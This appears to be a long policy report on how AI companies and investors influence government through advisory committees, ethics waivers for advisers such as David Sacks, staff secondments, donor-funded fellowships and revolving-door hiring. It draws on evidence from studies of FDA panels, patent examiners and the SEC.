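The balance requirement is the hardest to enforce, because the law does not define a fair balance. In 2024, according to Stuessy and Marchsteiner, an agency that chose to set up a committee had to submit a plan explaining how it would achieve balance. The current rules, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Federal Advisory Committee Management* (2025), call for the agency's criteria for choosing members and recommend that it consider which points of view it needs. They also require 7 days' notice of a meeting, down from 15 in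 2024. The General Services Administration's *Federal Management Regulation* (2025), which introduced these rules, describes the changes as streamlining that would also increase accountability.

Courts can enforce the balance requirement, but the remedy may be small. In 2020 a federal judge found that a presidential commission on policing had violated it because all the members came from law enforcement. The commission still published its report, with a disclaimer.

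### How a group falls outside the Act

The easiest way to avoid the Act is not to ask for collective advice. An agency can invite ten AI executives to a roundtable and ask each for an individual opinion, and as long as they do not meet regularly or make joint recommendations, it needs no charter, balance or minutes. The Code of Federal Regulations lists other exceptions:

- meetings with a trade association or advocacy group that already has a view it wants to share
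- meetings where an agency presents its own views to companies, or helps them write guidance for themselves
- subcommittees that report only to a parent committee, as long as the parent discusses their advice before adopting it
- committees that Congress has exempted, and those that the Director of National Intelligence exempts on national security grounds

The White House briefing on 4 August 2026 would probably fit one of these exceptions, because officials were presenting a finished framework. Company comments on the earlier draft could count as individual advice. The Act covers only the executive branch, so it did not apply to the Senate's AI Insight Forums.

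Most of these exceptions are reasonable, since an official should be able to hold a listening session without first filing a charter. But they give officials a reason to choose the format that leaves the least record. An agency that wants its own formal committee must explain in writing why the committee is essential, estimate its costs and show that it could not get the advice elsewhere. It can skip all of this by phoning the same people one by one, which the companies may also prefer.

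### Special government employees

The Act also does not cover an adviser who works alone. Such a person often becomes a special government employee, a category Congress created in 1962 so that agencies could use outside experts part-time. A special government employee may work, paid or unpaid, for up to 130 days in any 365, an average of two and a half days a week. Any day on which the adviser does more than trivial government work counts toward the limit, even if the work is a phone call from home.

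In return for the limit, the adviser gets looser ethics rules. A regular federal employee cannot take a private salary for doing government work, but a special government employee can keep an outside job and its pay. Many special government employees also report their finances only to their agency, in a confidential form, while senior full-time officials have to file a public one.

The criminal law on conflicts of interest still bars advisers from working on a matter that would affect their own finances, so an adviser with a conflict must sell the asset, recuse (stand aside from the decision) or get a waiver. The official who appointed the adviser can grant the usual waiver only after concluding that the interest is not substantial enough to be likely to affect the adviser's work. Members of advisory committees can also get a waiver if that official finds that the need for their expertise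 outweighs the conflict.

The side that wants the adviser decides whether to grant either kind of waiver. The size of an interest is also judged partly relative to the adviser's wealth, so a billionaire might get a waiver for a stake that would disqualify a professor.

### David Sacks at the White House

Trump chose Sacks as his AI and crypto adviser in December 2024 and made him an unpaid special government employee. Sacks remained a partner at his venture capital firm, Craft Ventures, which invests in AI and cryptocurrency companies. Over the next year he co-wrote the administration's AI Action Plan and pushed for an executive order against state AI laws.

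The White House granted Sacks two waivers. The crypto waiver, dated 5 March 2025, applied to "particular matters of general applicability concerning the digital asset industry", according to the American investigative news outlet The Lever. In ethics law, this phrase covers decisions that affect a whole industry, such as a new rule, but not a contract or case involving one company. So Sacks could help write crypto policy, but the waiver did not let him handle, for example, the licence application of a company he partly owned.

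David Sacks's second waiver covered his AI holdings. The New York Times investigation *Silicon Valley's Man in the White House Is Benefiting Himself* (2025) dates both waivers to March 2025, while *David Sacks and the blurred lines of government service*, an article by Connie Loizos, dates the AI waiver to June. The White House may have posted a March document in June. Axios (2025) reported in mid-June that a newly posted memo described Sacks as selling his stakes in companies such as xAI and Meta, and that he and Craft had already sold about $200 million of crypto-related assets.

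Both waivers found that the investments Sacks kept were "not so substantial" as to influence his work. But he and Craft still had more than 400 investments in technology companies with ties to AI, according to Michigan Public's *Trump tech adviser David Sacks under fire over vast AI investments* (2025). That count indicates how many companies his advice could affect, but not how much money he had at stake, and "ties to AI" could describe most technology start-ups by 2025.

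Critics objected to the waivers, the secrecy and the days he worked. Kathleen Clark, a law professor who specialises in government ethics, called the waivers "sham ethics waivers" and compared them to a presidential pardon granted in advance. Senator Elizabeth Warren pointed out, in a letter to the government's ethics office that the Senate Banking Committee published, that his financial disclosure was not public, so outsiders could not check the claims in the crypto waiver. The Lever noted that the crypto waiver came a month after Trump fired the head of the ethics office.

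Clark described the waivers as unusually sweeping, and an earlier one helps show why. Andrew Slavitt, an investor in health companies, was a special government employee who worked on Covid-19 for President Biden. According to the White House's *Biden Admin. Chart for WHO and OVP Ethics Waivers Authorizations* (2023), he could work on pandemic matters that might affect several companies, including three Town Hall Ventures entities, but not on any matter in which one of them was a party. Sacks's crypto waiver had a similar restriction, covering only industry-wide matters. The main difference was that Slavitt's waiver concerned one emergency, while Sacks's covered the policy of an entire industry in which his firm invested.

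In a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2025), she and seven other members of Congress calculated that Sacks would have reached the 130-day limit on 25 July 2025 if he had worked every business day since the inauguration. Craft had said that Sacks split his weeks between Washington and California to stay under the limit, and the White House said it counted only days on which he worked as AI and crypto adviser. These statements are consistent with the rule only if the White House also counted the days when he did government work from California. No exact count was public, so the members asked for a list of the days he had worked.

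Sacks replied on *All-In*, the podcast he co-hosted throughout his time in the post. He said the job was not benefiting him, because he had sold "hundreds of millions of dollars" of investments at a cost to his own wealth. He also said the ethics office had approved the waivers and found no conflicts among his firm's investments. The sales were a real sacrifice if the investments later rose in value, as many AI stakes did. But his claim about conflicts is harder to reconcile with the waivers, since an adviser needs a waiver only if he has a conflict.

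It is still hard to show that Sacks's investments changed any policy. The clearest candidate is the December 2025 executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws that the administration considered onerous. OpenAI, Google and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz had lobbied for such a measure for months, and the White House had shelved the idea the first few times Sacks proposed it. His continuing access let him keep proposing it, which a company with one meeting could not have done. But Sacks disliked AI regulation on principle and also had money in the industry, so either motive could explain the order. Steve Bannon, who opposed the order, told NPR that the conflicts were not his main concern: "My bigger problem is his judgment." If Bannon was right, this was cultural capture, and a stricter waiver would not have prevented it.

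Sacks left the post in March 2026, saying that he was no longer a special government employee. AI Directory, a website that lists AI products, attributed the departure to the 130-day limit. He had been in the job for about 14 months, so he could have stayed within the limit only by working about half the time. The White House announced the same month that he would co-chair the president's science council, so he kept an advisory role after giving up his formal position.

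### Three bodies that advised on AI

Governments have set up many panels that advise on AI. Three of the best known had very different shares of members from industry.

| Body | Members | From industry | What became of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU High-Level Expert Group on AI (2018) | 52 | Nearly half, counting trade associations | Finished its work in 2020 |
| Homeland Security AI Safety and Security Board (2024) | 22 | 13 (59%) | Ended in January 2025 |
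| President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (2026) | 13, plus two co-chairs | 12 (92%) | Trump's current council |

The European Commission appointed its expert group in June 2018 to write ethics guidelines and recommend policy. Its members included employees of Google, IBM, SAP and Bosch, as well as academics, consumer groups and a trade union federation. One of the academics, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, helped draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He wrote in the German newspaper Der Tagesspiegel in April 2019 that industry members had resisted the phrase and that the final guidelines contained only "critical concerns".

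This is better evidence of influence than most advisory panels provide, because a member described both the draft and the objections. But it is one disappointed member's account, and the softer guidelines did not decide EU law. Two months later the same group recommended banning the mass scoring of citizens, and the AI Act, which became law in 2024, prohibits some kinds of social scoring.

The Homeland Security board advised on AI in critical infrastructure, such as power and transport. Its 13 executives included the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, but also the heads of an airline, an oil company and a defence contractor. Civil rights advocates, researchers and elected officials held most of the other seats. President Biden's order on AI created the board under a law that lets the homeland security secretary exempt advisory committees from FACA.

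In November 2024 the department published a voluntary framework, developed with the board, that divided responsibility for safety among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and government. The framework asked companies on the board to take on duties, which suggests it was not written simply to favor them, though most companies would also want such a framework to be voluntary. It had little time to have any effect before Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office and the department ended the memberships of all its advisory committees.

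The president's science council is much older, and each president appoints his own members. The White House's *President Trump Announces Appointments to President’s Council of Advisors* (2026) named 13 people, including Zuckerberg, Huang, Google co-founder Sergey Brin, Lisa Su of the chip company AMD, Larry Ellison and Safra Catz of Oracle, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. Two members run nuclear energy companies, which hope to sell power to data centres. Another, David Friedberg, co-hosts *All-In* with Sacks.

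Scientific American's *Trump's new science panel includes 9 tech billionaires* found only one university researcher on the list, the physicist John Martinis, who has also co-founded a quantum computing company. Trump's order setting up the council requires "diverse perspectives and expertise in science, technology, education, and innovation", according to the American Educational Research Association's *President Trump Announces Appointments to Science and Technology Advisory Council* (2026). A council with one academic hardly seems diverse in perspective, but because a president created it, nobody had to file a balance plan, even under the older rules. Biden's council had 30 members, mostly academics, though Su served on it too, as did senior scientists from Nvidia and Microsoft.

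The council also represents the AI industry unevenly. Google and Meta, which develop frontier models, have members on it, while OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft have none. Goldman (2026), in *Trump taps Zuckerberg, Huang, Ellison for tech advisory council*, noted the absence of Altman and Elon Musk. But Musk and Trump spoke by phone in May 2026, around the time Trump postponed his AI order, so a company without a seat can still reach the president.

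### What drug advisory committees show

The share of industry members is weak evidence of whether ties to industry affect the advice. The best evidence comes from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which asks panels of outside experts to vote on questions about new drugs. The votes are public, and members must declare their financial interests. In *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, Pham-Kanter (2014) used these records to compare members who had ties to the sponsor (the company whose drug was under review) with members who had no ties to any affected company. The study covered 1,379 members who cast 15,739 votes at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011.

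| Member's ties | Odds of voting for the sponsor, compared with members who had none | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Any financial interest in the sponsor only | 1.49 times | 0.03 |
| Interests in both the sponsor and its competitors | 1.16 times | 0.48 |
| Seat on an advisory board for the sponsor only | 4.97 times | 0.005 |

If members without ties voted for a drug 60% of the time, members with 1.49 times the odds would do so about 69% of the time, and members with 4.97 times the odds about 88%. The p-value is the chance of seeing a gap at least this large if the ties made no difference. The 4.97 figure, for company advisory boards, is large but imprecise. Judging from its p-value, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.6 to 15.

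Pham-Kanter concluded that exclusive ties are associated with a bias towards the sponsor, while ties to both sides are not. That is plausible, since a member with interests in two rivals has less to gain from helping either. But a rough calculation from her figures suggests that the difference between 1.49 and 1.16 could easily be due to chance. As with the drug-company meals, a good opinion of the drug may also have led to the ties, rather than the reverse.

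A few biased votes may also leave a panel's verdict unchanged, because a panel that would have voted 10 to 3 can lose a vote or two to bias and still reach the same answer. Pham-Kanter's findings are therefore consistent with later research, reported by Gaffney (2015) in *Conflicts of Interest on FDA's Advisory Committees Don't Matter Much, Paper Finds*, that found conflicts of interest had little practical effect on vote outcomes. The FDA then makes its own decision. According to *Association of Advisory Committee Votes With US Food and Drug Administration Decision-Making*, it followed its advisers in most cases between 2010 and 2021, and when it disagreed, it tended to be more willing to approve the drug than they were.

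The finding about exclusive ties is less reassuring for AI panels than for drug panels. A drug vote can help one company at the expense of its rivals, so an adviser's interests on both sides may partly cancel out. A testing requirement for frontier models, by contrast, would cost every developer money, so an investor with stakes in hundreds of AI companies, as Sacks had through Craft, has no rival stake to offset a preference for lighter rules.

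AI panels would also be much harder to study because they mostly publish agreed reports and do not record how each member voted. If a panel recorded its members' votes and interests, researchers could repeat Pham-Kanter's study, although they would need data from far more than a handful of meetings to detect an effect of the size she found.

FDA panels also reserve seats for patients and consumers, whose ties to industry can be less obvious. Kanter and Mankowitz (2026), in *Prevalence of ties to industry-funded organizations among patient and consumer representatives*, point out that the FDA has paid less attention to these members, some of whom are active in advocacy groups that take money from drug companies. An AI panel could have the same problem with its civil society seats, because AI companies and people who made fortunes from them fund many of the groups that work on AI policy, including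 some that want stricter rules.

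## Company staff on loan to government

Companies usually lend staff to government through secondment, a temporary placement in another organisation during which the person keeps their original employer. A company employee on loan to a ministry can spend two or three days a week with the officials who are writing a policy, and may write part of it, while a member of an advisory council may attend a few meetings a year. Governments also host externally funded posts, where a research funder, charity or company pays for somebody to work in a government office or on a government project.

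### How a loan works

The British government has published the most detail about secondments, because departments have to advertise for secondees. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology says its fellowship placed outside experts in its policy teams for two or three days a week over 12 months. Applicants needed an ordinary employment contract and a link to one of nine partner organisations. Most of the partners were learned societies or professional bodies, but one was the trade group techUK.

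Staff on loan to government are still paid by their employer. DSIT refunded employers for the days worked, up to the equivalent civil service pay. No10 Innovation Fellows, a Downing Street scheme for AI specialists, refunds up to £85,000. If a frontier AI company lent that scheme an engineer who earned £300,000, the company would bear £215,000 of the cost. The taxpayer would get the engineer cheaply, and the company would in effect be paying to have an employee inside government.

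A secondee reports day to day to a manager in the department. DSIT treated secondment as a form of civil service recruitment, so its secondees had to follow the Civil Service Code, which requires integrity, honesty, objectivity and impartiality. But the home employer still decides the secondee's next promotion, and the secondee may own shares in the company.

The information a secondee can see depends on their team. A secondee on a team preparing a law would normally see drafts and advice to ministers, and perhaps what rival companies have told the department in confidence. DSIT offered its fellows training and contact with senior officials outside their own teams.

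The paperwork is clearest for academics. Under a template from the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office (FCDO, 2026), the employer, the department, the outside funder and the fellow all sign one agreement. Under a model agreement from the research funding body UK Research and Innovation (UKRI, 2025), the fellow reports to a line manager in the department but never joins its payroll, and must pass security checks and sign a conflict-of-interest declaration. FCDO guidance makes fellows who keep links to their home employer responsible for learning the rules that apply during and after the placement. Government Digital and Data's *Digital Secondments Programme Brochure* (2026), which covers technical specialists entering senior grades, asks applicants to declare any outside interests.

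Declaring a conflict of interest helps only if someone then keeps the person away from the related work. That is easy if the conflict involves one contract, but much harder if an AI company's employee joins a team that writes AI policy.

Secondees return to their employers with knowledge and contacts. DSIT told employers that returning staff would understand "how to feed into policy work effectively". techUK's *DSIT opportunities* promised fellows "rare access to government decision-making". DSIT said in a press release that earlier fellows had shaped major government strategies and returned to their organisations with "powerful new insights". These are advertisements, so they probably exaggerate, but they show that the government openly offered companies better access to policymaking as a reason to lend staff.

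The government dismantled DSIT in July 2026, after applications for the fellowship's fourth round had closed and before placements were due to start. Some of the department's functions still had no permanent home in September, according to MLex's *UK govt details unfinished transfers after scrapping tech ministry* (2026). It is unclear how many fellows took up their posts.

### Expertise and framing

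The case for these loans is strong because few people understand frontier AI well, and most of them can earn far more than a civil servant. One past fellow, Andy Harrison of the defence technology company QinetiQ, joined DSIT's data protection policy team after three decades of helping organisations use data. Another, Asiya Khan of the University of Plymouth, worked part-time on AI risk and moved with her team to what is now UK AISI.

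Without secondees, a department would have to rely more on what companies tell it in briefings. An official can question a secondee every week, ask how a claim would hold up against a rival's evidence, and expect an answer that follows the Civil Service Code. This may protect against information capture better than meeting lobbyists from the secondee's company.

As with advisory panels, the risk is that ministers never see an option the company dislikes, but a secondee may also write the department's first draft. A secondee drafting advice on testing AI models might sincerely think an option that would delay releases is silly and leave it out, and everyone at their company may agree. Cultural capture works through assumptions people don't notice, and the Code's ban on bias does little about these.

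Some of DSIT's placements were close to decisions of this kind. In April 2026, it sought a Frontier AI Fellow to help the government's chief scientific adviser give advice on AI capabilities and risks (DSIT, 2026). It also sought a fellow for a team preparing legislation on the AI Growth Lab, a scheme to let companies try out AI products that current regulation hinders.

Two more fellows, one expert in AI and one in the creative industries, were to join the team working on AI and copyright. Recruiting from both sides is a sensible way to limit either side's influence over how the issue is framed. However, the advertisement for the AI expert already described copyright as "a significant constraint" on training general-purpose models in the UK, a view AI developers share. Officials had adopted that view before any fellow arrived, so if the team later favours developers, the AI fellow may not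 be the cause.

The best-known complaint about secondments in Britain came in 2013 from Margaret Hodge, who chaired the House of Commons committee that scrutinises public spending. According to the trade magazine Taxation (2015), she said that accountancy firms lent staff to the Treasury to advise on tax law, and that those staff could find loopholes in the new law for clients when they went back. Her committee pointed to KPMG, whose staff had advised the government on a new tax break for income from patents. The firm then published a brochure for clients called "Patent box: what's in it for you?"

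The Treasury replied that it benefits from secondments from many kinds of organisation, and disclosed that the four largest accountancy firms had lent it only eight people from 2012 to 2014. Accountancy Age's *Treasury reveals level of Big Four secondments* (2015) treats that figure as refuting the claims of undue influence. But where the eight worked matters more than how many there were, and the Treasury said that its secondees' teams included the one for business and international tax. The KPMG case is good evidence that a firm can profit from what its staff learn in government, but weaker evidence that the staff changed the law in the firm's favour, since ministers wanted the tax break anyway.

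No study has measured how company secondees affect AI policy. Pham-Kanter's findings on US drug panels suggest they may have an influence, since a secondee's salary is a stronger tie to a company than most of those she studied. But panel members vote in public, whereas a secondee's contribution isn't identified in a draft published under the department's name.

### The Treasury's refusal to name companies

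The most recent British figures come from the Treasury, which had 41 secondments in and 33 out between October 2025 and September 2026. The journalist Adam Ramsay obtained the totals through a freedom-of-information request and reported them in *Treasury hiding which businesses are placing staff inside it* (2026). The department refused to name the organisations involved, saying that full details of individual secondments would be personal data, and Ramsay has appealed. A year earlier it had given him the names for 2024-25, which included a financial industry lobbyist working inside the department.

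The Treasury's reason has some basis, because if a small firm lends one person, naming the firm may be enough for people in the industry to work out who it is. But the department had named organisations to Parliament only six months before. Parallel Parliament's *Treasury* (2026), a copy of a written answer from May, lists those that had lent the department staff since July 2024, including the insurer Aviva, Lloyds, the consultancy Oliver Wyman, PricewaterhouseCoopers and TheCityUK, which lobbies for financial services. The list covers almost eight of the twelve months in Ramsay's request.

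In December the Treasury gave a peer a breakdown of its staff loans by sector, published in UK Parliament's *Treasury* (2026). Financial companies had lent it 20 people, industrial companies two, and charities and other non-governmental organisations none. If both answers count the same people, about half of the 41 came from finance. The Treasury lent six people to these sectors, all of them to finance.

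The reported Treasury cases mostly involve financial firms, and no AI developer appears on the May list. They matter for AI mainly because they show how little departments have to disclose. The Department for Work and Pensions named the organisations it exchanged staff with when an MP asked, according to UK Parliament's *Department for Work and Pensions* (2026). But Spotlight on Corruption's *Levelling the playing field* (2025) found that none of the six departments it studied routinely published details of secondments.

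### AI companies' staff in British government

There seems to be no published case of Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind seconding an employee to a UK department or to UK AISI, which is weak evidence that it has not happened. The Serious Fraud Office told a requester in 2025 that it did not hold information on how many people technology and AI companies had seconded to it since July 2024 (SFO, 2025). This could mean that there were none, or that nobody had recorded them in that way.

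The government's published agreements with the three companies do not mention secondments or staff exchange. All three agreements are voluntary, and these are the closest passages:

- **Anthropic, February 2025.** Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides "will continue their research collaboration" through UK AISI.
- **OpenAI, July 2025.** DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) raises the possibility of "a new technical information sharing programme" with UK AISI, and of "tailored AI skills workshops".
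- **Google DeepMind, December 2025.** Under DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025), the company "may offer engineering expertise and other support" for work with departments and the government's own AI team.

The last phrase could cover lending engineers, but also a few phone calls. UK AISI's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind* describes a separate research agreement that provides for "dedicated work between our teams", but joint research does not require either side to lend staff. The one explicit promise to exchange staff is between governments. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding* with Britain, a 2025 technology agreement, includes plans for "exchanging talent between the Institutes", meaning UK AISI and CAISI.

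Company engineers also work inside the British government as suppliers. Anthropic says its engineers "will work alongside civil servants" at the Government Digital Service while they build an assistant for job seekers. The stated aim is for the government to maintain the system itself later. These engineers have no formal part in writing AI rules, so the risk that they will shape how officials see regulation is smaller than with a policy secondee. They will still get to know officials, and a department that depends on a company's product has a reason to stay on good terms with the company.

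Meta has funded posts without supplying its own staff. It gave $1 million for fellows to spend a year building open-source AI tools for transport and national security, through a scheme run by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI. The four fellows named in PublicTechnology's *Government brings in Anthropic and Meta to support service transformation* (2026) came from three universities and the institute. This gives Meta less control than a secondment would, but it still gets public credit, and ministers have a reason to be grateful.

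Some people hold public and industry jobs at the same time. Matt Clifford, who chairs the public research agency ARIA, took a senior job at Anthropic in 2026 and intended to remain its chair while working there. *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), a letter from the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, calls this a clear conflict of interest. This dual role is not a loan, but it raises the same question of what someone can learn in one job and use in the other.

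### American schemes

The United States has several ways to borrow outside staff, and they differ in whether a company can take part directly.

| Scheme | Whom government gets | Who pays them |
|---|---|---|
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act assignments | Staff of universities, state and local governments and some non-profits | The agency, the home employer or both |
| Pentagon's Public-Private Talent Exchange | Company employees | The company |
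| US Tech Force | Mostly early-career recruits, with some company employees on leave | The government |
| Army Reserve's Detachment 201 | Technology executives who keep their jobs | The Army for reserve duty, the company for the main job |
| Congressional fellowships | Experts chosen by a non-profit | The non-profit, from its donors' money |

An AI company cannot lend staff to the government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 because for-profit companies are not eligible, but a research institute that takes money from AI companies or their investors can. Assignments last up to two years and can be extended by two more, and assigned staff must follow federal conflict-of-interest law.

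The Pentagon's exchange is closest to a British secondment, but the law behind it sets stricter terms than any in the British documents above. The company must keep paying its employee and cannot charge that cost to the government. The employee counts as a federal official under the criminal laws on bribery and conflicts of interest, and may not see trade secrets or other non-public information that would be commercially valuable to their own company. That last rule directly addresses Hodge's complaint, though it would be hard to enforce once the employee is working inside the Pentagon.

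The Trump administration launched the US Tech Force in December 2025 to place about 1,000 technologists in federal agencies for two years. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI were among the partner companies, which could nominate employees to take leave and become government staff. Because US law treats a future employer's financial interests like the official's own, someone who has arranged to return to OpenAI would normally have to stay out of decisions that affect OpenAI. Most of the planned work was building software and modernising agencies, which gives participants less influence over frontier AI rules than a policy post would.

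Detachment 201 drew the most attention. In June 2025 the Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives as lieutenant colonels: Shyam Sankar of Palantir, Andrew Bosworth of Meta, Kevin Weil of OpenAI, and Bob McGrew, a former OpenAI research chief who was advising Thinking Machines Lab. They were to spend about 120 hours a year advising the Army on its use of technology. Critics saw an obvious conflict of interest because the executives' companies sell or hope to sell to the military. The Army said the men would not work on matters involving their employers.

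Three days after the ceremony, the Pentagon announced a contract with OpenAI worth up to $200 million. The commissions are very unlikely to have caused it, because a contract that size takes much longer than three days to arrange. The larger concern is later contracts, and whether a firewall can work when the same person advises an army on what to buy and runs part of a company that makes it.

### Fellowships that AI donors fund

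Congressional fellows work in a lawmaker's office while a non-profit pays them. In October 2023 Politico reported on the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which had placed fellows in federal agencies and in the offices of senators working on AI. Horizon's main funder was Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker since renamed Coefficient Giving. Most of Open Philanthropy's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook who had also invested in Anthropic.

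Critics said the fellows would shift lawmakers' attention from present harms, such as biased software, to speculative catastrophes. They also said the remedies favoured in those circles, such as licences for advanced models, would protect the leading developers from competition. Horizon and Open Philanthropy denied pushing a policy agenda and said the fellowships were meant to give government technical expertise it lacked.

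Both could be right, because a programme can leave its fellows free to say what they like and still influence policy by choosing people who already share its concerns. A company can do the same when it picks which employee to lend. However, Moskovitz's stake in Anthropic is poor evidence that the fellowships served Anthropic, because Open Philanthropy had funded work on AI risk for years before the company existed.

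Politico reported in December 2023 that Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia were helping to fund a group of AI fellows in Senate offices through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. The association chose the fellows, so no company placed its own employee with a senator. But it is odd for lawmakers to get their AI expertise from people paid partly by companies they may regulate.

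House ethics rules bar offices from giving sponsored fellows duties that benefit the sponsor, other than by broadening the fellow's own knowledge. This rule is fairly easy to apply when the sponsor is a company with a stake in a bill before the committee, but much harder when the sponsor's whole purpose is to improve AI policy as it sees it, because almost any AI work could count as a benefit.

No study shows whether these fellowships changed any AI law. Comparing bills from offices with and without fellows would not show this, because senators who ask for an AI fellow probably already wanted to legislate on AI.

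## Hiring between government and AI companies

Some people move between jobs in government and AI companies, as when a White House adviser joins OpenAI or an Anthropic researcher takes a government job. Unlike company staff on loan to a ministry, they change employers rather than returning when a placement ends. These "revolving door" moves leave records, so researchers have been able to test their effects on large numbers of decisions. The decisions they studied involved patents, securities cases and lobbying, but not AI.

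### How a job move can influence policy

An official who hopes to work for an AI company has a reason to be lenient with it even without a job offer. Zingales made this argument about regulators in general. A government tester might find, for example, that a new model sometimes gives useful advice on making a pathogen, and have to decide how serious the problem is. If the tester would like a job with the developer, calling the problem minor may feel safer. The developer benefits from that leniency even if it never hires the tester.

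Companies can also hire former officials for their contacts. A company that hires a former White House adviser gets someone who knows which official will decide a question and whose calls that official will answer. In this case the person who does the favour is still in government, and may think of it as helping an old colleague.

People who move from industry into government bring the industry's outlook with them, and company staff on loan to government can do the same. This cultural capture can happen even if recruits feel no loyalty to their old employer and have sold all their shares in it.

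The opposing view is that job moves improve regulation. Law firms that defend companies want to hire government lawyers who have won hard cases, which gives ambitious government lawyers a reason to bring such cases. Recruits from industry, like secondees, also have knowledge that governments lack. Paul Christiano, who had worked on AI safety at OpenAI, led that work at the US AI Safety Institute, and Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, became chief scientist at UK AISI. Both institutes would have found it hard to test frontier models without such people.

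### Favours for a future employer

Officials may be more lenient toward firms they hope to join than toward others. The best test of this comes from the US patent office, where examiners decide whether to grant patents. Many examiners leave after a few years for the law firms that file patent applications. After two years, an examiner earns roughly $75,000 to $104,000, while a patent attorney can start at up to $160,000.

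Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, linked more than a million patent applications to the examiner who handled each one and the law firm that filed it, then identified which examiners later joined which firms. Because each examiner saw applications from many firms, and each firm's applications went to many examiners, they could account for examiners who were lenient with everyone and firms that filed good applications. The patent office also assigns applications almost at random within each specialist team, so examiners had little chance to pick the easy ones.

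Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to the firms that later hired them. An examiner who would otherwise have approved 60 of a firm's 100 applications would have approved about 68 to 71.

An examiner might join a firm because they like its work, without ever having tried to please it. Tabakovic and Wollmann tested for this in several ways.

- **Nearby firms.** Examiners who want to move to a particular city have a reason to please several firms there. Grant rates were 6.2% to 11% higher for other firms in the same ZIP code as the eventual employer.
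- **Hiring years.** The leniency was greatest when private employers were hiring heavily, and weaker in recessions. An examiner's taste in law firms should not depend on the economy.
- **Universities.** Examiners who left often took jobs near the university where they had studied. Before leaving, they had granted more patents to firms near that university. Examiners who stayed at the patent office had not.

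The extra patents also seem to have been worse. Later inventors cited them 21% to 27% less often on average, as one would expect if examiners had let weaker applications through.

This is good evidence that officials favour possible employers, and the effect is large. Tabakovic and Wollmann stress that this favouritism does not require an explicit deal, since a tacit understanding or a social norm would produce the same pattern. They decline to recommend a ban on later jobs because it might deter talented people from joining the patent office, and because the hope of a better job may make examiners work harder even as it biases them.

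By contrast, lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices US financial markets, were on the whole tougher if they later joined firms that defend companies against it, according to *Does the Revolving Door Affect the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes?* (deHaan, Koh and colleagues, 2014). The study followed the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading accounts between 1990 and 2007. It measured how tough each case was, for example by whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant and how much of investors' losses it recovered. The published version, *The Revolving Door and the SEC’s Enforcement Outcomes*, also reports some signs of favour-seeking among lawyers based in Washington.

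The two results are compatible. Court cases are public, so law firms can see who fought them well, and a reputation for toughness is worth money to a lawyer. A patent examiner's leniency on one application is almost invisible except to the firm that benefits. Supervisors must approve examiners' decisions, but Tabakovic and Wollmann describe that approval as mostly a rubber stamp.

People who test frontier models for a government may have reasons to be both tough and lenient towards developers that could later hire them. Developers want to hire people who are good at finding flaws, which rewards toughness. But governments rarely publish their test results in full, so testers who played down a flaw might please the developer without damaging their own reputation. If this reasoning is right, the risk of leniency is greatest where a single official makes an unpublished judgement, and smaller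 for written rules, which many people read before they take effect.

Findings from other industries are also mixed. Tabakovic and Wollmann note that earlier research on bank examiners tended not to find capture. Analysts at credit rating agencies gave higher ratings to companies they later joined, but the difference was about a tenth of the normal variation in ratings. *Revolving Elites* (Cox and Thomas, 2019) calls the research on departing SEC staff inconclusive.

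### What contacts are worth

A former official's contacts are hard to separate from their knowledge, because both come from the same job. *Revolving door lobbyists* (Blanes i Vidal, Draca and Fons-Rosen, 2012) separates them by studying Washington lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator and looking at what happened to their revenue when that senator left office. At that point the lobbyist loses a powerful friend but still knows just as much about how the Senate works.

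When a senator left office, lobbyists who had worked for that senator lost 24% of their revenue, or about $182,000 a year for a typical lobbyist. Their revenue fell immediately and did not recover, and the drop was larger for those tied to more senior senators. Blanes i Vidal and colleagues also found a drop when they looked only at unexpected departures, which lobbyists and their clients could not have prepared for.

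So clients were paying for the connection. But the lobbyists kept about three quarters of their revenue, which suggests that clients also valued their knowledge or other contacts. The study does not show that the connection changed any law, because it measured only what clients paid, and clients may overestimate the value of access.

A second study of the SEC measures something closer to a regulatory outcome. When SEC staff doubt something in a company's public filing, they send a comment letter asking about it, and the company may have to amend the filing. *The SEC Revolving Door and Comment Letters* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that companies using former SEC lawyers had about 32% lower odds of amending than companies using other lawyers. For example, if companies using other lawyers amended half the time, those using former SEC lawyers would have amended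 about 40% of the time.

The effect came mainly from lawyers who had recently left the SEC. The researchers take this as a sign that knowing former colleagues helped, which is plausible. But lawyers who left recently also know the staff's current habits better, and fewer amendments might mean only that these lawyers explained a sound filing well.

Such moves are common at the SEC. According to Chicago Booth's *Should We Stop the Revolving Door?*, the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, found that former staff had filed 789 notices in five years saying they intended to represent outside companies before the agency, sometimes within days of leaving.

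### The outlook that recruits bring

No study of this kind exists for outlook, because nobody can observe what officials would have believed if they had worked somewhere else. Researchers can at least see where an agency's staff come from. According to an article in ProMarket, none of the upper or middle managers in the SEC's enforcement division in January 2020 had ever worked for the plaintiffs' bar, the lawyers who sue companies on behalf of shareholders. Only five of the lawyers identified as working in the division in 2019 had any such experience, and none of those who worked there in 2015 left to do traditional plaintiffs' work.

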